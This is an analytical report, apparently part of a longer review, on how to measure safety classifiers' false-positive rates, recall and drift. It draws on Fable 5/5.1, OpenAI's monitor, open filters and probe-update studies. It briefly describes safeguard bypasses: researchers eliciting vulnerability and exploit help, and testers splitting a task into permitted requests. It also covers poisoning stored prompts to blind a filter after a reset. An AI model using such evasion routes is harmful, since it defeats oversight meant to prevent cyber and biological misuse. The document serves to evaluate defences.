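*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside study, tested for false positives using 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that researchers use to test language models. It took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent each question separately. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

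| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how the body senses chemicals. All 43 blocks were in the four subjects related to biology and chemistry, where the rate was 72%. These subjects supplied half of the questions, so the overall rate was 36%. If they made up 7% of Fable 5's sessions, with one question per session and no blocks elsewhere, the same classifiers would fire in 5% of sessions. The two headline figures can therefore differ sevenfold even if the classifiers treat each question the same way.

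The 36% therefore depends heavily on the choice of subjects. The results for each subject are more useful, but each rests on only 15 questions. The classifiers blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, which is still compatible with a true block rate of up to about 8%. They appeared to treat school biology more strictly than virology, but that could also be chance.

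Whether these blocks count as false positives depends on the definition. A student revising for a biology exam would count them. But Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to fall back at launch, and its later system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Under that definition, a classifier that blocked every biology question would have a low false positive rate as long as the policy was to block biology. A disclosure rule would have the same problem if it let developers define "harmless" by their own policy.

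The computer security result is harder to reconcile with the near-total refusals Vals AI found on cybersecurity questions. The classifiers may flag practical security tasks but not textbook questions. If so, even a rate for "cybersecurity requests" would be too coarse for a customer who wants to know whether the model will help with a particular job.

### Blocking over 99% of one technique

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic restored access on 1 July after adding a classifier that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

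This rate is the share of attempts with that technique in Anthropic's tests that the new classifier blocked. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts, which matters for a rate this close to 100%. A perfect result in 100 attempts would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 3.6%. Anthropic also did not explain how much the attempts varied, so it is unclear whether the classifier would recognise a reworded version.

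When an attacker can try again, a classifier's miss rate matters more than its block rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and repeated failures may draw attention, since Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Even so, a classifier that blocks 99.9% of attempts offers considerably better protection against a patient attacker than one that blocks 99%.

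Anthropic describes the behaviour behind the technique as only routine defensive work. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. The 99% figure therefore mainly measures how often the classifier blocks a borderline activity. Its recall for dangerous cyberattacks could be higher or lower.

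The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed this in the same announcement but gave no figure, so a customer could not tell whether the change would interrupt one debugging session in a thousand or one in twenty.

### An 85% cut in biology fallbacks

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution with more detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. Users should now get answers about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, which now goes to the newer Claude Opus 5.

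The 85% is the share of biology fallbacks before the update that the update removed. Neither count measures only errors, because fallbacks include correct blocks. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology requests blocked, so most of the removed fallbacks were surely for harmless requests. But the figure could still be 85% if the classifier had also begun to miss many dangerous requests, as this invented example shows.

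| | Before | After, no new misses | After, half of harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 950 | 100 | 125 |
| All fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Recall figures from before and after the update would have been much more informative. Anthropic also did not give the starting block rate. If the classifier had previously blocked 72% of questions like those in the MMLU test, an even 85% cut would leave about 11% blocked. The actual cut is bound to be uneven, because Anthropic relaxed the rules for everyday health questions and kept them for virology.

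Ways to reduce fallbacks include raising the threshold, improving the classifier, and deciding that some topics no longer need blocking. Anthropic seems to have done all three here, but only improving the classifier gives fewer false positives at the same recall. Unblocking topics is a change of policy, though it may be a sensible one.

### Recall and block rates for Fable 5.1

Anthropic published more informative tests with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. It explains that a probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a language model, and that the system combines both verdicts to decide whether to block. According to the system card, the classifiers "fully saturate" its recall test, which covers both prohibited and high-risk dual-use activity, meaning that they flagged essentially every example. The text accompanying the result does not give the number of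 examples or their difficulty.

A two-stage system needs to be tested with both stages together. Suppose the probe sends 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones to the language model, which then flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. The whole system has a recall of 93.1% and an FPR of 0.1%. Testing only the requests the probe sent on would give a recall of 95% and an FPR of 2%, both wrong for the whole system.

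This may affect another of the card's tests, on the search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic used a language model to label real traffic that its monitoring probes had identified. If those probes resemble the one in the filter, the test probably leaves out harmful requests that the filter would miss, which would make the recall look too high. TikTok's "recall" probably has a similar flaw.

To measure how often its classifiers block harmless requests, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. The card shows the share of these sessions that each model's classifiers block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. This share is an FPR for a defined group of users, and it is more relevant to people who defend computer systems than an average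 over all sessions. It doesn't measure how often the classifiers interrupt programmers whose work is unrelated to security.

Part of the improvement again comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more typical of attackers than defenders. At the same time, the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. Block rates for a fixed set of requests can show the combined effect of these changes, but not how much of it came from a better classifier.

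A benchmark comparison gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards hinder programmers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) pointed out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had no cyber content. If that explains the whole gap, the safeguards affected at least about 5% of the tasks. The share is probably higher, because the fallback model would have solved some of the affected tasks.

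### What attack tests measure

Developers often support their claims with red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. These tests usually measure the whole product, including the model's own refusals, so they don't isolate the classifier. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Such results show how much effort an attack takes, but they can't be converted into recall.

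The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 by running an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. The attacker obtained useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

In ten sessions, however, Trajectory Labs' testers divided a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four sessions produced a working exploit, though the testers also needed a less capable model to build it. A classifier that judges each request separately could miss all four attacks and still have perfect recall by its own definition. For such attacks, it would be better to evaluate the whole task and define success by whether the attacker reached the goal.

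### Both error rates, but for the model's own refusals

The same system card does publish both kinds of error, with margins of error, for a different safeguard. Anthropic trains the models themselves to refuse harmful requests, and tests this with the production classifiers off, using clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table shows results with and without Claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation.

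| Model and setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, no system prompt | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5, Claude.ai | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |

Adding the system prompt makes both models handle more harmful requests safely but also refuse more harmless ones, much as lowering a threshold would. By contrast, moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 on Claude.ai reduces refusals of harmless requests while keeping the share of harmful requests handled safely practically the same, so Fable 5.1 is better on this test. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 does worse than Fable 5 on harmful requests and has almost no room to improve on harmless ones.

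The 0.34% does not include harmless requests that the classifiers block, so it is not the full share of harmless requests for which Fable 5.1 withholds its answer. But the table shows that Anthropic can publish such pairs of figures. A similar table for the classifiers, with separate rows for biology, cybersecurity and ordinary programming, would answer most of the questions that the launch figures left open.

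Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, introduced the current version. Fable 5.2 keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. There is a good case for treating these groups differently, because a vetted laboratory is less likely to be planning an attack than an anonymous user and loses far more when a filter blocks biology. But a developer with verification programmes would have to state an operating point for each setting, since a single one can't describe both.

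### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models includes an unusually clear recall figure. Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to obtain dangerous biological information and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. In OpenAI's simulation, its monitor, a model trained to reason about such content, blocked all but four of these conversations, a recall of 98.7%.

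Readers can see the numerator, the denominator and where the conversations came from. With four misses in 309, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 96.7% to 99.6%. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not include attackers who change their approach after a block, and said it relied on human monitoring for such attackers.

OpenAI published the figure without a false positive rate, so readers cannot tell whether the monitor separated harmful conversations from harmless ones or just flagged many of both. The figure also cannot be used to rank OpenAI's monitor against Anthropic's research classifiers, which stopped about 95% of otherwise successful attacks. OpenAI counted conversations produced by human testers, while Anthropic counted synthetic prompts, so the higher figure may reflect an easier test.

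### The main claims compared

The table lists the main claims about classifiers. "Adversarial" means that someone designed the inputs to get past the safeguards.

| Claim | Recall given | FPR given | Unit counted | Test set described | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, constitutional classifiers (2025) | Nearly: 4.4% of attacks succeeded, down from 86% | Nearly: refusals rose by 0.38 points | Prompts and conversations | Yes | Adversarial and ordinary |
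| Anthropic, Fable 5 safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | No | Only a rough upper limit | Sessions | Barely | Ordinary |
| Anthropic, new Fable 5 classifier blocks over 99% | For one technique | No, only that it rose | Attempts | No | Adversarial |
| Anthropic, 85% fewer biology fallbacks on Fable 5 | No | No, only a change in fallbacks | Fallbacks | Barely | Apparently ordinary |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 cyber classifiers | Yes, close to 100% | Charted for defensive security work | Examples and sessions | Partly | Harmful examples and sampled traffic |
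| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini biology monitor (2025) | Yes, 98.7% | No | Conversations | Yes | Adversarial, but not adaptive |

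## Open safety classifiers compared at the same false-positive rate

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures for their misuse classifiers cannot be ranked, because each company chose its own test items and threshold. Anyone can run an open-weight classifier, so outsiders can test several on the same items and set each threshold to give the same false-positive rate (FPR). *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models this way. It is the most direct test so far of whether buyers learn something from recall at a fixed FPR that they would not learn from the usual headline score.

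### Eight models and one limit on wrong flags

Iris Content Guard (ICG) is a filter that the AI company Reflection built to review logged conversations between users and AI assistants. It scores each request or response between 0 and 1 in each of 14 harm categories and by default flags it if any score reaches 0.5.

The researchers compared it with seven other open models. Four are dedicated safety filters: Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard and two sizes of GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The other three are general-purpose language models prompted to act as filters. The researchers gave ICG's policy as instructions to all of these models except Qwen3Guard, which has a built-in policy.

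The test set has 3,195 requests, of which 1,479 are harmful, and 4,338 responses, of which 1,040 are harmful. For each model, the researchers chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the safe items, separately for requests and responses. Each model could therefore wrongly flag at most 85 of the 1,716 safe requests. The prompted models write a verdict instead of a score, so the researchers derived a score from the probability that the model assigned to "harmful" as opposed to "safe".

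### Similar F1, very different recall

Papers on safety filters usually lead with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It weights a missed harmful item the same as a wrong flag, and it doesn't count harmless items that the filter correctly lets through.

The table shows the results for requests. The default recall is a new calculation from the published F1 scores and counts of wrong flags.

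| Model | F1 | Default recall | Default FPR | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 91% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 87% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 88% | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 82% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 78.4% | 86% | 29.3% | 43.2% | 57.9% |
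| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 65% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 74.7% | 63% | 5.1% | 62.3% | 70.4% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 73.5% | 70% | 17.4% | 40.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 64.0% | 50% | 5.9% | 47.1% | 61.9% |

DeepSeek nearly ties with ICG on F1, but at the 5% false-positive limit it catches 46.6% of harmful requests, while ICG catches 78.6%. Some rankings reverse. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B trails DeepSeek by 12 points on F1 but leads it by almost 20 points at the 5% limit.

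At a 10% false-positive limit, DeepSeek is ahead of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B again and almost level with ICG. The ranking also changes for responses. Shieldstral catches 65.7% of harmful responses at the 5% limit and GLM catches 48.3%, but at 10% GLM leads by 87.0% to 76.3%. A regulator that required recall at one fixed false-positive rate would therefore partly decide which product looks best by choosing that rate. Reporting recall at two or three rates would make the results much harder to misread.

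F1 also depends on the share of requests that are harmful, because precision does. That share is about 46% in this test set. If it were only 1%, with the same recall and FPR, DeepSeek's F1 at its default threshold would be about 17% and ICG's about 14%, reversing their order.

A filter can also raise its F1 just by flagging more. Qwen3Guard labels items as safe, controversial or unsafe, and its strict mode counts controversial items as harmful. On requests, this raises F1 from 64.0% to 78.4% and the FPR from 5.9% to 29.3%. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that strict mode also raised F1 on prompts from Taiwan but tripled the FPR. Politics was the subject of 18 of strict mode's 21 false positives on those prompts.

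*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) avoids this confusion by reporting F1 and AUROC separately. Showing the model Laya similar past moderation decisions often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

### Why a stricter threshold costs reasoning models so much

By default, DeepSeek wrongly flags 148 safe requests. Meeting the 5% false-positive limit means removing at least 63 of those flags, which also removes about 600 correct ones. For ICG, it means removing at least 114 wrong flags but only about 180 correct ones.

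Ovalle and colleagues attribute the difference to the effect that Chegini and colleagues found. The scores of reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1, so wrong flags score about as high as correct ones. ICG's scores are more spread out because the researchers trained it to produce scores, partly by having it match a larger model's probabilities.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, also a reasoning model, has a default FPR of 4.8% on requests, which is already within the limit, and its recall hardly changes. On responses, its default FPR is 10.1%, and meeting the limit cuts its recall from about 68% to 35%.

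It is less clear how much of the clustering comes from reasoning itself. With less reasoning, DeepSeek's recall on requests at the 5% limit rose from 46.6% to 55.1%, and Qwen3.8's from 66.1% to 70.6%, but GLM's fell from 51.2% to 41.2%. Chegini and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they ran the same models with reasoning on and off. The loss of recall they found at a 1% FPR was smaller at 3% and 5%.

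The result also depends on how the evaluator obtains a score. In one of their tests, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, with its reasoning switched off, had an average recall of 30.6% at 1% FPR when they used its verdict probabilities, but 10.0% when they asked it to state its confidence as a number. In another, on detecting fabricated answers, averaging the scores with and without reasoning roughly matched or beat the better of the two. A competitor chose the scoring method behind DeepSeek's 46.6% recall, and a company that deployed DeepSeek as a filter might well find a better method.

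### How far to trust the comparison

Reflection built ICG, the winning model, and also wrote the policy and created the test set. It trained ICG on that policy, while the prompted models were only given it as instructions. These are good reasons to discount the size of ICG's lead. They matter much less for the comparison between DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, since Reflection built neither model and gave both the same policy.

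The researchers set each threshold on the same items they used to measure recall, which is an obvious weakness, so they also tried choosing thresholds on one part of the data and testing them on the rest. No model's recall at the 5% limit changed by more than 1.2 points.

The labels are harder to check. A panel of three language models labelled the test responses. A different panel labelled ICG's training data and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. If the test labels are wrong about as often as that panel disagreed with humans, some of the flags counted in the 5% false-positive rate are probably correct.

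ICG also doesn't lead in every category. It catches 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons, while the highest rate among the other models is 65.6%. For cyberattacks, the figures are 76.3% and 80.6%. Each gap amounts to only a few requests, but a buyer worried mainly about catastrophic misuse should not rely on the overall figure.

A 5% FPR limit is reasonable for ICG's purpose, which is deciding which logged conversations a person should read. It is very loose for a filter that blocks requests as they arrive. Chegini and colleagues note that such filters often need an FPR below 1%. The test set is too small to estimate such low rates reliably, since 1% of its safe requests is only 17 and 0.1% is one or two.

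Some of the safe requests are deliberately borderline, so a threshold that flags 5% of them may flag far fewer ordinary requests. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, but a threshold chosen this way can still go out of date.

They also tested the models on ten public benchmarks, but reported only F1. After they removed the roughly 16% of items whose labels conflicted with their policy, ICG and the three general-purpose models all averaged between 93% and 94%. Many models exceeded 95% on several benchmarks, and the researchers concluded that these benchmarks are close to saturated. On the original labels, Shieldstral averaged slightly higher than ICG on requests and clearly higher on responses, so the ranking depends on whose policy the labels follow.

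### ExpGuard at 1% and 5%

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter limit in *ExpGuard*. ExpGuard is an open filter for finance, medicine and law, where technical terms can hide harmful requests. For example, a user might ask how to obscure "haircuts", the reductions lenders apply to the value of risky assets. The researchers compared ExpGuard with WildGuard, an older general-purpose filter, on a test set they had built themselves.

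| | ExpGuard, prompts | WildGuard, prompts | ExpGuard, responses | WildGuard, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.3% | 84.4% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Default recall | 89.5% | 75.3% | 89.5% | 62.9% |
| Default FPR | 2.4% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 86.2% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 91.3% | 78.2% | 86.6% | 82.0% |

ExpGuard is clearly better than WildGuard on prompts by every measure. On responses, it leads by 15 points on F1, but by less than five points on recall at a 5% false-positive rate, and it has no lead at 1%. Much of the F1 gap seems to come from the default thresholds. At those thresholds, ExpGuard catches more harmful responses partly because it flags more responses overall, including about six times as many safe ones as WildGuard.

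The tie at 1% is uncertain. The overall figure is the average across the three fields, and ExpGuard leads in finance but trails in medicine and law. The published percentages imply that the set contains only 124 safe legal responses, so a 1% limit allows one wrong flag among them. The threshold then depends on how the filter scores one or two unusual items. One wrong flag in 124 is also compatible with a true FPR of up to about 4.4%. A tester would need about 10,000 safe items to measure an FPR of 1% from 100 wrong flags. Any rule that requires reporting recall at a low FPR should therefore also require reporting the number of safe test items.

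Choi and colleagues also ran the filters on public benchmarks. On Aegis 2.0, a set of prompts labelled by people, WildGuard had a higher F1 (80.8%) than Meta's Llama Guard 3 (76.4%). But WildGuard wrongly flagged 41.2% of the safe prompts by default. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 4.6% of the harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 44.1%. Choi and colleagues built neither filter, so they had no obvious reason to favour one. Public benchmarks can still reveal large differences at a low FPR, at least between these older filters.

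### Filters that return a verdict without a score

Choi and colleagues also tested four filters that companies offer as online services, but left them out of the results at a fixed FPR. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters on more than 100,000 synthetic examples. They explained that many such services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, do not provide scores or confidence values. Without scores, outsiders can't set their own threshold or draw an ROC curve. Kang, Chen and colleagues therefore reported F1, recall and the FPR based on each filter's verdicts.

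They also doubted that the verdict probabilities of open models are calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 90% of the items scored 0.9 are harmful. The doubt about calibration is a weaker objection, because an ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Halving a calibrated filter's scores would make them uncalibrated but leave the curve unchanged.

Verdicts alone give only one operating point, which can be hard to interpret. Azure's filter, for example, caught less than 3% of the harmful examples in every domain except social media. It may be unable to recognise these harms, or it may recognise many of them but have a default threshold too strict to flag them. A buyer could fix the second problem but not the first, and a single operating point doesn't show which problem the filter has.

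The companies' documentation suggests that outsiders could learn somewhat more. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the service rates its confidence that content is harmful as none, low, medium or high, and customers choose among three active filter strengths. A tester could run the same items at each strength to get three operating points. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a 0-to-7 scale for text, which allows up to seven cut-offs.

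Microsoft's scale measures how serious the consequences of showing the content would be rather than how likely the content is to be harmful. A customer who blocks only level 4 and above lets milder insults through on purpose. Whether those insults count as misses depends on the customer's policy, so an operating point for such a filter has to include the level at which content counts as harmful.

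A provider of a filter with a few fixed settings could publish the recall and FPR of each one. Suppose a filter has three settings, with recall of 50%, 70% and 85% at FPRs of 0.4%, 2% and 7%. Although none has an FPR of exactly 1%, the provider can still report the best recall at an FPR of no more than 1%, which is 50%. Ovalle and colleagues used the same rule. It puts filters with few settings at a disadvantage, but their customers can only use those settings too. If the provider keeps finer scores internally, it could also publish the full curve without giving customers each item's score.

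A filter that only answers "safe" or "unsafe" still has a recall and an FPR, which its provider can measure on labelled items. If the filter is a prompted language model, the provider should also state which version of the instructions it tested, because changing the wording can affect the result much as changing a threshold does. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall at 1% FPR on one dataset rose from 21.5% to 40.1%.

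## How a stated operating point goes out of date

Even a carefully measured recall and false-positive rate (FPR) can be wrong a few months after a provider publishes them. The operating point can move without any change to the filter or its threshold if the developer updates the language model that the filter reads, users start sending different material, or attackers change their methods. The effect of a model update is especially easy to overlook because the AUROC may barely change even when the operating point moves.

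### A frozen probe on an updated model

Activation probes, which Google DeepMind uses on Gemini, are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. Developers train each probe on the states of one particular model. A new version of the model may represent the same request differently, and the probe will then give the request a different score.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much a probe's operating point shifts when the underlying model is updated. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a successor and ran the same test prompts again without changing the probe or threshold. They did this for 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of them on a second dataset,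 for 18 test cells in total.

The FPR at least doubled in ten cells and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The AUROC in that cell fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and no other cell had a larger change. Recall rose from 40% to 79%, but only because the probe flagged far more prompts of both kinds.

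Eight of the ten rises come from the first half of the study, where nearly all the updates turned a base model into a chat model. Few providers would make that switch with a filter already in place. Four of the updates in the second half were more realistic, with a newer chat model replacing an older one.

| Update | FPR after, as a multiple of FPR before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
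|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |

Two of these four updates changed little. The Mistral update is the most worrying because it halved recall and also reduced wrong flags, so users would have had no reason to complain.

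Shire and Kim's results show what can happen if a developer doesn't reset its thresholds with each release. Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed system, and a careful developer may well reset its thresholds every time.

### Why the AUROC stays the same

Suppose a filter scores ten harmless and five harmful items, and flags everything that scores 55 or more.

- Harmless items: 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 60
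- Harmful items: 42, 50, 65, 70, 80

At a threshold of 55, the filter flags one harmless item and three harmful ones. An update could then raise or lower every score by 15 points without changing the threshold.

| | Harmless items flagged, of 10 | Harmful items flagged, of 5 | FPR | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 3 | 10% | 60% | 0.94 |
| Every score 15 higher | 3 | 5 | 30% | 100% | 0.94 |
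| Every score 15 lower | 0 | 2 | 0% | 40% | 0.94 |

Adding the same number to every score does not change the order of the items, so the ROC curve and the AUROC stay the same. But raising every score by 15 has the same effect on the operating point as lowering the threshold to 40.

Real updates don't always shift scores uniformly. Shire and Kim found that a uniform shift predicted the new FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of 63 cells from the second half of the study. Also allowing for a change in the spread of the scores raised this to 90.5%.

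This makes the AUROC a poor test of whether a filter still works as stated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two open models after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, rarely did much damage. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Duan concludes that fine-tuning should trigger a new check by default, which seems right. But when Shire and Kim applied Duan's AUROC criteria to their own 18 cells, the criteria flagged none.

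Shire and Kim did better by estimating the new FPR from the scores of stored harmless prompts. In a larger set of 156 cells across many model layers, this check caught 92% of the cells where the FPR had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on the AUROC caught 2%. The check raised a false alarm in about 10% of the cells where the FPR had changed less.

### Resetting the threshold

The obvious fix, which requires no new labels, is to run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that again flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 prompts in nine cells, and in every cell the average false positive rate was between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

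The reset restores the FPR but not necessarily the old recall. In the cell with the largest rise, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. Duan's results suggest the loss can be larger when an update damages the ranking. Across all the updates Duan tested, probes for harmful requests lost a median of 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% FPR, while their median AUROC fell by only 0.024.

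The stored prompts must also resemble the traffic for which the provider set the threshold, and they must be protected from tampering. When Shire and Kim hid ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000, the filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts after the reset, because a 1% limit on 1,000 prompts allows ten flags and the planted prompts accounted for all ten. In another test, an attacker who controlled the update reduced detection of one category of harm in three of five runs without triggering the AUROC rule or a warning from the FPR estimate. A provider that remeasures only the FPR can therefore miss a serious failure, though a separate set of labelled harmful prompts did reveal this one.

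Filters that read text instead of internal states do not depend on the model version in this way, but their scores can shift whenever the developer retrains them. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, proposes rescaling the scores at each release so that each score always corresponds to the same FPR, such as 0.1% for a score of 0.5. Customers could then keep their thresholds, though recall could still change between releases. Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, tested the method on a credit card fraud detector and measured an FPR of 0.1005% at a score of 0.5. The method may work as well for successive releases of a safety filter, but this test does not show that it does.

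### When ordinary traffic changes

Even if the filter and the model stay the same, the FPR changes when users send different kinds of harmless material. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple probe that wrongly flagged 1.01% of short coding prompts and, at the same threshold, 13.55% of very long prompts, which they made by adding whole code repositories to short ones. The probe they selected for further work wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.23% of the long ones.

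Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found even larger differences for three published detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text that a model will read). Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a sample of 399 harmless prompts. The detectors then wrongly flagged 39.7%, 14.5% and 2.7% of ordinary emails and tables. The sample was small, but sampling error cannot explain gaps as large as the first two.

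Suppose a service uses the first detector, and documents make up 10% of its harmless traffic. The detector's overall FPR would be about 5%. If the service then promotes its document tools and documents rise to 50% of harmless traffic, the FPR would rise to about 20%.

Smaller changes can matter too. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that rewording prompts without changing their meaning reduced F1 at a fixed threshold more than it reduced AUROC.

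These experiments compare one kind of input with another, and none followed a live service over time. Berlin describes harmless traffic as more stable than attacks, which is plausible for gradual change. But a new product feature can change user inputs within days.

### When attackers change their methods

Recall is harder to keep up to date, because attackers have a reason to look for whatever the filter misses. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreaks and ordinary requests from ten months of 2023, trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. At an FPR of 0.1%, its recall fell from 99.8% to 94.5% over nine months, which means it went from missing about one jailbreak in 500 to missing about one in 18.

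Because the researchers held the FPR constant, this loss means the curve itself fell, and moving the threshold could restore recall only by producing more false positives. Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions kept recall at 99.7%. But even the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods absent from its training data. The study also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so recall could fall faster against people trying to evade it.

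Kramár and colleagues tested what happens when attacks change but the filter doesn't. They had a language model rewrite known cyberattack requests and checked that the answers were still harmful. The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to act as a filter.

| Filter | FPR on short coding prompts | Recall on plain attacks | Recall on rewritten attacks |
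|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 91.4% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 91.4% | 79.4% |

The two filters have the same recall on plain attacks, but the probe misses about twice as many rewritten ones. A buyer who saw only the recall on plain attacks would not know about this difference.

Public benchmarks can similarly overstate how well a filter works. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public benchmarks and 33.8% on new prompts. The smallest drop among the models tested was 6.5 percentage points. The researchers suspect that some models were trained on the benchmarks. These scores seem to be overall accuracy, so the figures for recall may differ.

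Sometimes the filter can still distinguish the new attacks from harmless text, and only the threshold is wrong. Biswas also tested a language model as a detector, again with a threshold set for a 1% FPR on ordinary prompts. It missed 31% of the attacks in the original dataset and 80.5% of a different kind of attack, hidden in documents. Yet its AUROC on the document attacks was 0.909, and it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. A lower threshold would have caught many more of these attacks. A provider needs labelled examples of the new attacks as well as the old ones to find this out.

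### What a dated claim needs to contain

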